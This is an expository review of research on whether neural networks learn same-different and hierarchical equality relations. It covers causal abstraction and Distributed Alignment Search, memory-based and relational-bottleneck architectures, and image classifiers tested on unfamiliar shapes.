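### Why some networks learn equality cheaply

Later work found very different data requirements for the basic task. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) trained a plain feed-forward network to make same-different judgments on half of a set of symbols and tested it on the other half. The network generalized almost perfectly only when the whole set had more than about 4,000 symbols. Still, other researchers had described the task as impossible for such a network.

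Tong and Pehlevan attribute much of the variation to learning richness, the degree to which a network's internal activity changes during training. In a "rich" network, the hidden units adapt to the task, while in a "lazy" one they stay close to their random starting point, and the network has to rely on whatever they happen to respond to. Richness depends on a few settings, including the learning rate and the scale of the final layer.

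For rich networks they derive an approximate accuracy on new items after training on L distinct symbols, for L of 3 or more:

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½ Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives about 91% for three symbols, 97% for five and more than 99.9% for ten. It doesn't include the length of the vectors, and in simulations longer vectors made no difference. For lazy networks, there is a proven upper bound on error under which the number of symbols needed grows, at worst, with the square of the vector length, so doubling the length may require four times as many symbols. In simulations, the rich networks also learned weights with the same structure as the hand-built solution, with a few units that add the two items and stronger ones that subtract them.

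Tong and Pehlevan also relaxed the requirement that matching items be identical. When they added random noise to each item, rich networks came close to the best accuracy possible with that noise. They then trained networks on images, where "same" could mean the same pattern in two places, the same five-square shape after rotation, or two photographs of the same kind of thing. Richer networks generally needed fewer examples, but the richest did worst on the photographs, possibly because it memorized the training images. The photograph task also used features from a larger, pretrained image network.

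They suggest that pigeons may resemble lazy networks and people rich ones. They acknowledge that this is speculation, since nobody can directly measure learning richness in a living brain.

### Looking for a = b inside the network

A network that solves every hierarchical equality problem may still not compute both a = b and c = d as intermediate steps. It might, for instance, compute only a = b and then get the answer in one step. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network implements one such algorithm rather than another. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a value in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory, with hierarchical equality over triangles, squares and pentagons as a worked example.

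The test is a form of activation patching with two inputs, a base and a source. If the base is AB, CC, its pairs are different and same, so the answer is "false". If the source is DD, EF, copying the algorithm's value of [a=b] from source to base changes it from 0 to 1. The base then has two "same" pairs, and the answer becomes "true". If the network stores [a=b] in a particular place, copying the activity there should also change its answer to "true", even though C, D, E and F are all different items. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible swaps have the same effect in the network and the algorithm.

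It isn't obvious which units of a trained network represent [a=b], because the network usually spreads each value over many units. A hand-built network can give [a=b] its own units. Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper on computational explanation describes a network that takes four single numbers as inputs and whose first two hidden units are ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). Both are 0 when a equals b, and exactly one is positive when they differ, so a researcher can swap the value of [a=b] by swapping the values of those two units.

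Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that answers "true" only if two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its hidden units hold 0.94p − 0.34q and 0.34p + 0.94q, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. In their example, the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. Copying the first hidden unit from the source to the base, in the hope of copying p, changes it from −0.34 to 0.60. The sum becomes 1.54, so the network still answers "false". Changing p to 1 in the algorithm would give "true", so the swap seems to show that the network doesn't represent p.

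The hidden units are p and q rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating the two hidden values back recovers p and q. Copying the first coordinate now gives p = 1, q = 1. After the values are rotated forward again, they sum to 1.88, and the answer is "true". The network did represent p, but along a direction that combines both units.

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates will stand for [a=b] and how many for [c=d], then generates many base and source inputs and works out the algorithm's answer after each swap. The search adjusts the rotation step by step with gradient descent, the method used to train networks, until swapping those coordinates makes the network give the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal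 interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates, with some coordinates reserved for activity that doesn't matter to the algorithm.

Geiger, Wu and their co-authors applied it to a network with three layers of 16 units that solved hierarchical equality perfectly, including for new items. The table gives the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agreed, where chance is about 0.50.

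| Values the algorithm computes first | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b and c = d | DAS, 8 coordinates each | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| a = b only | DAS, 8 coordinates | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which item a is | DAS, 8 coordinates | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| a = b and c = d | Best groups of whole units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| a = b and c = d | Whole units closest to the DAS rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

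The first layer therefore represents both equalities, and swapping either one there always produces the answer the algorithm predicts. A search restricted to whole units would have missed them. The search fails in the later layers, perhaps because the network has already combined the two values into one result.

The scores are the best of three runs on the swaps used to fit the rotation. Memorization can't explain the high scores, because a rotation of 16 numbers has only 120 adjustable parameters, too few to memorize the 640,000 examples used. The low scores are more doubtful, because the search can miss a rotation that works. For example, if swapping both equalities works perfectly, then swapping a = b alone must work with the same rotation, yet the search for that one reached only 0.90.

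A network that appears to store a relation may instead store the two items and compare them later. Geiger, Wu and their co-authors tested for this by applying a second rotation within the coordinates for a = b, looking for the identity of a. Agreement was 0.51, so they concluded that the network had encoded the relation itself. The same test gave a different result for BERT, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. DAS had found coordinates that seemed to hold the relation between "taxi" and "car" (a man in a taxi is also in a car). The second rotation split these coordinates into the identities of the two words, with agreement of 0.97 or more, so BERT had stored the two words together.

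### How much can the search invent?

A sufficiently flexible search might find any algorithm in any network. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran DAS on untrained networks that answered hierarchical equality at chance. DAS couldn't raise agreement at all in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was many times larger than the 16-number input, because there was then enough random structure for the search to exploit.

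Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped the restriction to rotations in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that if any reversible transformation is allowed, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof mainly assumes that the network loses no information about its input from layer to layer, that every layer can still lead to every answer, and that the network is big enough for the algorithm to fit.

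They then repeated the hierarchical equality experiment. With rotations, they saw the same drop in the third layer. When they replaced the rotation with a ten-layer reversible neural network, agreement was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer showed that the equalities sit in the first layer. With the most complex transformations, agreement exceeded 80% even on a randomly initialized network. These scores come from held-out swaps, so they don't reflect simple memorization, but a transformation this powerful can do part of the task itself.

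This is a serious objection to causal abstraction without limits on the transformations, but it weakens the result with rotations less. Sutter and colleagues found that simple transformations became more accurate as the network trained, whereas complex ones did well from the start. A score that rises with training at least reflects something the network learned. They leaned towards a similar view in another experiment, where the task was to work out who receives a gift in a sentence, but said they couldn't justify the intuition formally. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which they cite, found that several different algorithms can fit the same network, so even a perfect score doesn't show that an algorithm is the only correct description.

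One result from Geiger, Wu and their co-authors also complicates the claim that the network stores only the relation. None of their transformations could swap the identity of the first item, and agreement stayed around 50%. But further tests suggested that the hidden layers do encode that identity, and that the transformations weren't powerful enough to isolate it. The near-chance score is therefore poor evidence that the identity is absent from the coordinates for a = b, where they looked for it, though the further tests don't show that it is there.

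### Which algorithm explains the network?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost any object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues (2025) treat the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of this argument.

The second of their two circuits for hierarchical equality has no part that computes just c = d. One gate computes [a=b], and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The value of [c=d] can still be recovered, because it is 1 exactly when the final answer agrees with [a=b]. A transformation can therefore turn this circuit into the standard one with three equality gates, but the changes it requires are awkward. To set [a=b] to 1 as the standard circuit would, a researcher has to fix the first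 gate at 1 and also rewire the second to depend only on c and d.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the second circuit implements the three-gate algorithm in a minimal sense, because someone who knows the transformation can control the circuit exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation, because they think a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with untested inputs.

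The paper's example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child uses the three-gate algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. If she fails, the part of her mind that seemed to represent "same" represents at most "same shape" or "same expression". Rotations have an advantage here because the rest of the network is more likely to be able to use a value for new inputs if that value lies in a simple direction. This is a reason to prefer rotations but not a proof, and the paper predicts that some networks will need more complicated transformations.

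There is some evidence that the approach works in larger models. The paper cites research in which using rotations to find an algorithm's variables helped predict whether a model would perform well on changed versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. The corresponding test for the equality network would keep the rotation fixed, feed in a kind of vector absent from training, and check whether swapping [a=b] still changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. The swaps in the 2023 paper all used random vectors like those the network was trained on.

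## Networks with a separate memory for roles, tested on unseen characters

Plain networks can learn hierarchical equality, but those of Geiger and colleagues needed tens of thousands of examples unless the researchers fixed the order of the comparisons. Another approach builds the split between items and relations into the network. The part that works out the answer receives no information about the items except how similar they are. In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) built such a network, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), and tested it on problems made from 100 small images of characters.

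The four tasks were same-different, relational match-to-sample (RMTS), distribution-of-three and identity rules. In distribution-of-three, the second row repeats the three characters of the first in some order, with the last one missing, and the network picks the missing character from four options. In the identity-rule task, the first row follows the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA, and the network picks the character that makes the second row follow the same pattern.

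Webb and colleagues withheld 0, 50, 85 or 95 of the 100 characters from training and tested only on the withheld ones, or on new arrangements of familiar characters when none were withheld. For the same-different task they also withheld 98, leaving two characters and four training problems: AA, BB, AB and BA. With 95 withheld, the remaining five characters gave 480 RMTS problems, exactly the number possible if no two pairs in a problem share a character. So these problems contained no object match, and a network that only matched items would score 50%.

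### How the memory carries the relation

The ESBN processes the characters one at a time, each in its own image:

1. An encoder, a small image network, turns the image into an item vector of 128 numbers.
2. The controller, a recurrent network, produces a vector of its own. It uses only what it has retrieved from memory so far.
3. The network compares the item vector with every item vector in memory by dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results.
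4. Each stored item vector has one of the controller's earlier vectors beside it. The network averages these, with most weight on those whose items resemble the current one, and adds a confidence value that rises with the similarity. The controller receives the result at the next step.
5. The network stores the new item vector and the controller's new vector side by side.

The item vectors act as keys and the controller's vectors as values, although the 2020 paper uses the two names the other way round. Item vectors never reach the controller. In an ABA row, the third image matches the first, so the controller gets back whatever it wrote at the first position, and it would get back the same thing for any other ABA row. Webb and colleagues examined the controller's stored vectors in a network trained on the distribution-of-three task with five characters. The vectors for the first three positions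 were almost the same for new characters as for familiar ones, so they worked like labels for "first image", "second image" and "third image".

The network needs the confidence value to solve the same-different task. When the second image arrives, the memory holds only one entry, which gets all the weight whether or not it matches the image. The retrieved vector is therefore the same for AA and AB, and only the confidence value differs. Without the confidence value, the network scored 50% on this task. It still reached 96% on RMTS with 95 characters withheld, but it learned much more slowly.

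### Accuracy as the training characters run out

The table gives percentage accuracy on the test problems, averaged over ten trained networks. Chance is 50% for the first two tasks and 25% for the others.

| Task | Network | 0 withheld | 50 | 85 | 95 | 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-different | ESBN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.3 |
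| | Recurrent (LSTM) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 69.4 | 54.8 |
| RMTS | ESBN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | – |
| | Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 79.8 | – |
| | Recurrent (LSTM) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 94.9 | 60.7 | – |
| Distribution-of-three | ESBN | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.7 | – |
| | Transformer | 88.7 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 32.1 | – |
| | Recurrent (LSTM) | 96.0 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 34.8 | – |
| Identity rules | ESBN | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.2 | – |
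| | Transformer | 98.3 | 97.1 | 92.0 | 67.1 | – |
| | Recurrent (LSTM) | 98.9 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 62.5 | – |

The ESBN's advantage is large only when very few characters remain for training. It also learned in 100 to 200 training updates, while the other networks needed thousands or tens of thousands.

All the networks in the table used temporal context normalisation. For each of the 128 numbers, this step subtracts the mean across the items in a window, divides by their spread, and then applies a learned scale and shift. In RMTS the window was one pair. If A is (3, 1) and B is (1, 2), the means are 2 and 1.5 and the spreads are 1 and 0.5, so the pair AB becomes (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with a dot product of −2. The pair AA becomes (0, 0) and (0, 0), with a dot product of 0. Ignoring the learned scale and shift, every identical pair gives 0 and every other pair gives a negative number, so the normalisation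 does much of the comparison before the memory is used.

Without this step, the ESBN performed at chance on the same-different task no matter how many characters were withheld, and on RMTS when 85 or more were withheld. Webb and colleagues say that more tuning might have helped. The transformer's accuracy on RMTS with 95 characters withheld also fell, from 79.8% to 49.9%.

Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because the other networks had it too. They receive the normalised vectors themselves, and the pattern of plus and minus ones for a "different" pair depends on the characters, so a network that has seen only a few patterns can fail on new ones. The ESBN's dot product reduces every pattern to one number. An external memory isn't enough either, because the Neural Turing Machine, an earlier network with a single undivided memory, scored 80.1% on RMTS with 95 characters withheld,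 about the same as the transformer. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020), which describes an early version of the ESBN, also credits the separation of memory, since both networks retrieved items by content in the same way.

### The relational bottleneck

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, generalise the idea. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to the part that reasons. They derive it from information theory, where a good summary Z of an input X, used to predict an answer Y, minimises

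I(X; Z) − β × I(Z; Y)

I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how much compression the network should give up to keep the information needed for the answer. Finding the best summary Z is hard in general, so Webb and colleagues restrict Z in advance to one relation for each pair of items. This loses no information needed for the answer if the answer depends only on relations. RMTS has six items and so 15 possible pairs, but the answer depends on only three, the sample pair and the two option pairs.

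The simplest version, CoRelNet, drops the memory and the recurrent controller. It computes the similarity between every pair of items and passes the table of similarities to a feed-forward network. *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, which introduced CoRelNet, reports that the network generalized to new characters and some new relations. After training on triples of the forms AAA, ABA and BAA, CoRelNet matched triples of the forms ABC and AAB almost perfectly. Generalization got worse when the feed-forward network also received the item vectors.

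The same paper contains evidence against a simple ranking of the networks. The networks were trained on images of one family of geometric shapes and tested on others, which is closer to an out-of-distribution test than testing on new characters. An ordinary transformer scored 96% at judging whether objects were the same, while the ESBN scored 61%. When the task was to judge whether two rows followed the same pattern, the transformer was at chance, the ESBN scored 81% and CoRelNet scored 98%. The bottleneck helped most when the task was to compare relations, as in RMTS. But when the networks had to report separately whether colour and shape matched, the transformer scored 89% and CoRelNet only 47%, because CoRelNet's single similarity score per pair can't distinguish a colour match from a shape match.

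A bottleneck also allows some surface matching. It keeps a network from memorising what A looks like, but the similarity table still records that an A in the sample matches an A in one of the options. A network with a bottleneck could learn to choose the object match as easily as the relational match. The character problems can't show which it would choose, because none of their options is an object match.

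### The Abstractor

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, put the bottleneck into a transformer. In ordinary attention, each position i in the input receives a weighted sum of content from every position j:

output at i = Σ w(i, j) × content(j)

The weight w(i, j) comes from a dot product between a "query" computed from item i and a "key" computed from item j. The Abstractor keeps the weights but replaces the content with a learned vector s(j), called a symbol, which in the simplest version depends only on the position:

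output at i = Σ w(i, j) × s(j)

If the attention weights are split equally among identical items and are zero elsewhere, the third position receives ½s(1) + ½s(3) for any ABA sequence and ½s(2) + ½s(3) for any ABB sequence, so the output depends on the pattern and not on the items. Because queries and keys are computed separately, the Abstractor can also represent asymmetric relations, such as "greater than". Multiple heads can track several relations at once, such as colour and shape, and one Abstractor can feed another to represent relations between relations.

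Altabaa and colleagues didn't test relational match-to-sample. On a task of sorting ten random objects, the Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a standard transformer or an otherwise identical network with ordinary attention. It also learned the card game SET, where players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of four features, from fewer examples than CoRelNet. These experiments mostly measured how fast the networks learned. The sorting task tested new sequences of the same 48 objects used in training, so the result is weak evidence about unseen objects.

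Mathematics problems such as expanding polynomials require the content of the items as well as the relations between them, so the Abstractor worked alongside ordinary transformer parts that passed the content on. The combined model beat standard transformers on all five types of problem, including a transformer with about as many parameters. The best version chose each symbol partly by the item's features, which weakens the bottleneck.

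### When the shapes move

The character images were all the same size and style, and two "same" images were identical pixel for pixel. In *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, Puebla and Bowers (2023) tried a harder version, training six networks on 28,000 images of two outline shapes. They then tested the networks on 14 sets of same-different images, one of them in the training style. Five networks learned the training task. The sixth, the ESBN, was at chance on every set, and it learned the task only when each shape was centred in its own image.

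In a 2024 follow-up, Puebla and Bowers looked for the reason. With centred shapes, the ESBN learned in fewer than 20 passes through the data and generalized perfectly to every other kind of shape. With shapes at random positions, it couldn't learn. They then tested the networks trained on centred shapes with pairs of random-noise images. The probability of "same" was almost 1 for identical images and almost 0 if even one pixel differed.

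Puebla and Bowers attribute the ESBN's failures to the dot product, but if they kept the original normalisation, it probably contributed. The normalisation divides by the spread within the pair, so a tiny difference between two vectors becomes as large as a big one. This would produce both the sharp drop at one pixel and the failure with shifted shapes. Webb and his co-authors had defended the ESBN by saying it assumes an earlier stage has already separated the objects. Puebla and Bowers have the stronger argument, because their shifted shapes were already in separate images.

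The networks show the same weakness on the character problems. In *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* (2023), shifting the characters slightly caused a large drop in accuracy for several networks, including the ESBN, while the accuracy of GAMR, a guided-attention network, stayed stable. GAMR moves its attention around the image, stores what it finds in a memory, and compares the stored objects.

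Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, answered these criticisms with a new network. It uses slot attention, in which a small set of vectors compete to represent parts of the image until each represents one object. The network stores each object's position separately from its appearance, computes similarity from appearance alone, and then adds the positions back. They report strong generalization to new characters after training on as few as five, with all the characters in one image and each shifted by up to five pixels.

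Puebla and Bowers tested this network too in 2024. The table gives average accuracy on 13 kinds of image that were absent from training. Chance is 50%.

| Network | Identity matching | Same-different | Hierarchical equality | RMTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network (ResNet-50) | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| Slots, then a general comparison network | 81.7 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Slots with a relational bottleneck | 83.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
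| Guided attention with memory (GAMR) | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| Moving window of attention | 86.4 | 75.9 | 60.7 | 55.5 |
| Recurrent vision transformer | 81.7 | 67.5 | 49.8 | 50.0 |

Separating objects helped with identity matching, where all five newer designs beat the ordinary network by at least 16 points. On relational match-to-sample, only guided attention still beat the ordinary network. Accuracy also varied widely between kinds of image, which the averages don't show. GAMR, the best at the same-different task, did worst on shapes filled with black. Even when it was trained on nine kinds of image instead of one, its accuracy fell markedly on the four remaining kinds.

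The slot network's results in the two studies are compatible because the first tested held-out characters in a familiar style, whereas the second changed the style. The bottleneck keeps the details of the items out of the rule, but the encoder still has to learn which details to ignore. If the encoder represents a filled shape and an outline shape in unrelated ways, the bottleneck passes misleading similarities to the reasoning stage.

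### Does the bias have to be built in?

In 2020 Webb and colleagues concluded that a capacity for binding variables to items is necessary for human-like abstraction, but their results support a narrower claim. A plain recurrent network trained with 50 characters reached 99.8% on relational match-to-sample, so a separate memory for roles was unnecessary when the training set was varied enough. Tong and Pehlevan's networks had no bottleneck and needed only a handful of distinct symbols to learn simple equality.

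In a 2023 review, Webb and colleagues make the claim about efficiency instead. They accept that large language models can solve some analogy problems as well as college students, but object that the models train on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. The ESBN can learn a relation from as few as four examples, and children typically need fewer than 20. This comparison favours the ESBN, because a child judging whether two cards match has to ignore how they lie on the table, while the ESBN's four examples were pairs of centred images in which "same" meant identical pixels.

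Large pretrained models sometimes succeed without the built-in bias. Some image models carry same-different judgments over to several new kinds of image. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that the language model Llama3-70B completed ABA and ABB patterns of random tokens 95% of the time. Some of its early attention heads behave much like the Abstractor's, although nobody designed them to. Webb and Cohen co-wrote that study and the ESBN and Abstractor papers. The study weakens the case that engineers must build the separation in, but it supports the view that a network needs something like it, whether built in or learned.

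A separate memory for roles doesn't make the learned rule easy to read. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) objects that networks of this family represent relations as graded similarity scores and leave the rules they learn implicit in their weights.

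## Image classifiers judging whether two shapes are the same

The ESBN learned to compare outline shapes only when each shape was centred in its own image. An ordinary image classifier gets both shapes in one image and has to answer "same" or "different" without help in finding them.

Most research on this task has used convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. These networks slide small filters across the image that respond to local patterns such as edges, and later layers combine the responses into larger patterns. This works well for categories whose members look alike, but the category "same" includes both a pair of blue triangles and a pair of red circles. Matthew Ricci, a machine-learning researcher at Brown University, described the task to Quanta Magazine (2021) as the simplest question one can ask about an image without asking about its features.

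### The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test

François Fleuret and colleagues published the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) in 2011. It has 23 problems, each a set of line drawings that a hidden rule divides into two classes. In problem 1, a drawing belongs to one class if its two random closed curves are identical apart from their position. In problem 9, it belongs to one class if the largest of its three shapes lies between the other two. Most people work out the rules from a few examples.

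In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks, with two to six convolutional layers, on a million images per problem and tested them on another million. The networks did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about position. The hardest was problem 20, where one shape is the mirror image of the other across the line halfway between them. People needed about six examples on average to learn it, while the best network was barely above chance after training on a million.

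The SVRT problems use different drawings, which could have caused the gap. Kim and colleagues therefore built a second test in which every image can be used for both tasks. Each image contains small squares of random black and white pixels on a blank background. In one task the network judges whether any two squares are identical, and in the other it judges whether the squares lie side by side or one above the other. The networks trained on 20 million images and never saw the same set twice.

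The networks learned the position task almost immediately in every condition. On the sameness task, accuracy stayed at chance (50%) for a while and then jumped, though in some runs it never did. With images more than 60 pixels wide, more than half of the ten runs stayed at chance. In the runs where the networks learned the task, scores fell as the images got larger or the number of squares increased.

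Larger squares made no noticeable difference. Going from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels raises the number of possible squares from 512 to about 560 trillion, so the networks can't have been memorizing particular squares. Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learned subtraction templates, which are filters whose positive and negative regions cancel when they contain the same thing. This resembles the subtraction network that Geiger and colleagues wrote by hand, except that each template works only for squares a certain distance and direction apart. A picture 180 pixels wide allows about ten times as many of these relative positions as one 60 pixels wide. The hypothesis fits the learning curves, but Kim and colleagues did not look for the templates in the networks' weights.

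If the squares' positions make the task difficult, putting each square in its own image should remove the difficulty. Kim and colleagues did this, and gave each image its own copy of the convolutional layers, a design known as a Siamese network. The network learned the sameness task at every picture size within five million images. They concluded that brains probably solve the task by using attention, working memory and perceptual grouping to single out objects before comparing them.

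They also tested a relation network, which compares every pair of locations in the picture. They trained it on pairs of coloured shapes and left out one combination, such as cyan squares. Its accuracy rose to around 90% on the training pairs but stayed at chance on pairs with the missing combination, even though the network had seen cyan circles and green squares.

### Deeper networks and unfamiliar shapes

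Other researchers later cited these results as proof that networks without feedback can't learn sameness at all. Funke, Borowski and colleagues criticized this interpretation in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021). They repeated the SVRT experiments successfully with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. According to *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non–Local Tasks* (2021), it scored above 90% on every problem after only 28,000 training images. The same paper attributes this to a weakness of the test, in which two "different" shapes seldom resemble each other even roughly, so a crude comparison is enough.

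Another weakness is that the training and test drawings come from the same generator. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, made nine new kinds of image that follow the rule of problem 1 but look different. Their later studies of object-centred networks reused these images. They further trained ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet's more than a million labelled photographs, on 28,000 drawings from problem 1.

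They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "same" image gets a higher "same" score than a randomly chosen "different" one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. AUC is a lenient measure because a network can score well even if its cut-off between the two answers is wrong for the new images.

| Test images | AUC of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| New drawings of the training kind | Above 0.9 |
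| Irregular, regular and open polygons | 0.8 or higher |
| Polygons with thicker outlines; polygons against scrambled copies | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Coloured outlines; filled polygons; arrows; "lines" made of two open squares | 0.7 or lower |

Networks with 18 to 152 layers showed the same pattern. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* reports a similar failure, with near-chance performance on new shapes after same-different training.

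Puebla and Bowers then trained the networks on nine kinds of image and tested them on the tenth. Most scores improved, but every network still did poorly on the "lines" images. In another experiment, they trained the networks on all ten kinds, taught them to judge relative position as well, and tested them on four new kinds. The networks judged position perfectly on the new images, so they could evidently locate the shapes. They reached an acceptable score on sameness only for rectangles, and their usual mistake was to call different shapes "same".

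Puebla and Bowers also tested Kim and colleagues' proposal by putting each shape in a separate image. Siamese networks trained on irregular polygons still did poorly on the "lines" and the scrambled polygons. Puebla and Bowers concluded that current convolutional networks could not learn same-different relations, and that some symbolic mechanism might be necessary.

Some of the failures are weak evidence that the networks lack a general notion of sameness, because a network could have one and still miss the differences in these images. In a "different" pair of "lines", one object is the mirror image of the other, and two "different" rectangles may differ by only four pixels in width or height. The failures on coloured outlines and filled polygons are stronger evidence, because those images have the same kinds of difference that the networks handled well in plain outlines.

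### Four kinds of object and three kinds of pretraining

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a standard network can pass same-different tests with different pretraining and different examples. The study used 1,600 objects of each of four kinds: squiggles like those in the SVRT, handwritten characters, shapes with colours and textures, and photographs of real objects. Of each kind, 1,200 were for training, 300 for tuning and 100 for the final test. Each image shows two objects at random positions on a white background, and "same" means identical pixel by pixel.

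They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, whose attention heads work on small patches of the picture. Any patch can therefore interact with any other from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network can relate distant patches only in its later layers. Each network began in one of three states:

- with random weights (trained from scratch)
- pretrained on ImageNet, to name the object in a photograph
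- pretrained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match 400 million images with their captions

Each network then trained on 6,400 images of one kind, which is called fine-tuning if the network is pretrained. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks trained on squiggles. Each score is the median of five runs, and the columns for other kinds of image average the scores on characters, coloured shapes and photographs.

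| Starting state | ResNet-50, new squiggles | ResNet-50, other kinds | Transformer, new squiggles | Transformer, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 49.8 | 49.2 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| ImageNet | 84.8 | 59.9 | 95.4 | 61.3 |
| CLIP | 97.7 | 83.9 | 99.6 | 97.8 |

Trained from random weights, both networks memorized the training squiggles and stayed at chance on new ones. The transformer pretrained on ImageNet scored 95.4% on new squiggles, enough to pass the usual test with held-out items, but fell to about 61% when the objects changed. The CLIP transformer's accuracy barely dropped.

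The CLIP transformer also handled images in which matching objects differed in their pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues rendered 1,024 scenes with two three-dimensional objects on a table, each object turned to its own angle. CLIP transformers reached a median accuracy of 80–90% without training on such scenes, but the CLIP version of ResNet-50 didn't generalize consistently to them.

It isn't clear whether CLIP pretraining helps because of the number of images, their variety, or captions with phrases such as "two of". The pretrained features are not enough without fine-tuning. When Tartaglini and colleagues froze them and trained only a simple classifier on top, the classifier scored 82% on new squiggles but 51–56% on other kinds of images.

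### Colour and texture before shape

The CLIP transformer's performance depended heavily on the objects it was trained on. The rows show the training objects and the columns show the test objects.

| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
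| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

Networks trained on squiggles generalised to coloured shapes, but networks trained on coloured shapes scored exactly at chance on squiggles. In the coloured set, two "different" objects differ in colour, texture and shape, so a network can get every training image right by comparing colours, without learning to compare outlines. Squiggles have only outlines to compare, and comparing outlines also works for coloured shapes.

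To check which features the networks compared, Tartaglini and colleagues made test pairs that matched in some features but not others. A transformer trained from scratch on coloured shapes scored 92.9% on new coloured shapes, but it answered "same" for 86% of pairs that shared only their colour and for only 16% of pairs that shared texture and shape but not colour. CLIP pretraining weakened the reliance on colour alone, but the CLIP transformer still answered "same" for 89% of pairs that matched in colour and texture but not shape. When it was trained on plain grey versions of the same shapes, it answered "same" for only 2% of such pairs.

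Vision transformers can use shape when a task requires it. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that recent models separate objects from their background using shape cues that remain when random textures replace the original textures. Tartaglini and colleagues' transformers also learned to compare shapes, but only when the training images had no easier feature to use.

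Reliance on colour and texture doesn't fully explain the asymmetry. Training on grey shapes gave 93.3% accuracy on characters but only 55.6% on squiggles, perhaps because the set contains just 16 distinct outlines. A misplaced cut-off between "same" and "different" also accounts for part of the failure. The CLIP transformer trained on coloured shapes scored 55.4% on characters, but its AUC was 0.91, so it usually gave matching pairs a higher "same" score than non-matching pairs. On squiggles its AUC was only 0.62.

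Tartaglini and colleagues trained the CLIP transformer on pairs of random-noise squares, hoping to force it to compare objects pixel by pixel. It scored 95.3% on new noise squares, 97.1% on coloured shapes and 96.9% on photographs, but 50.3% on squiggles. They suspect that it compared one small patch of each object, a method that works for textured objects but fails for squiggles because they are mostly empty space.

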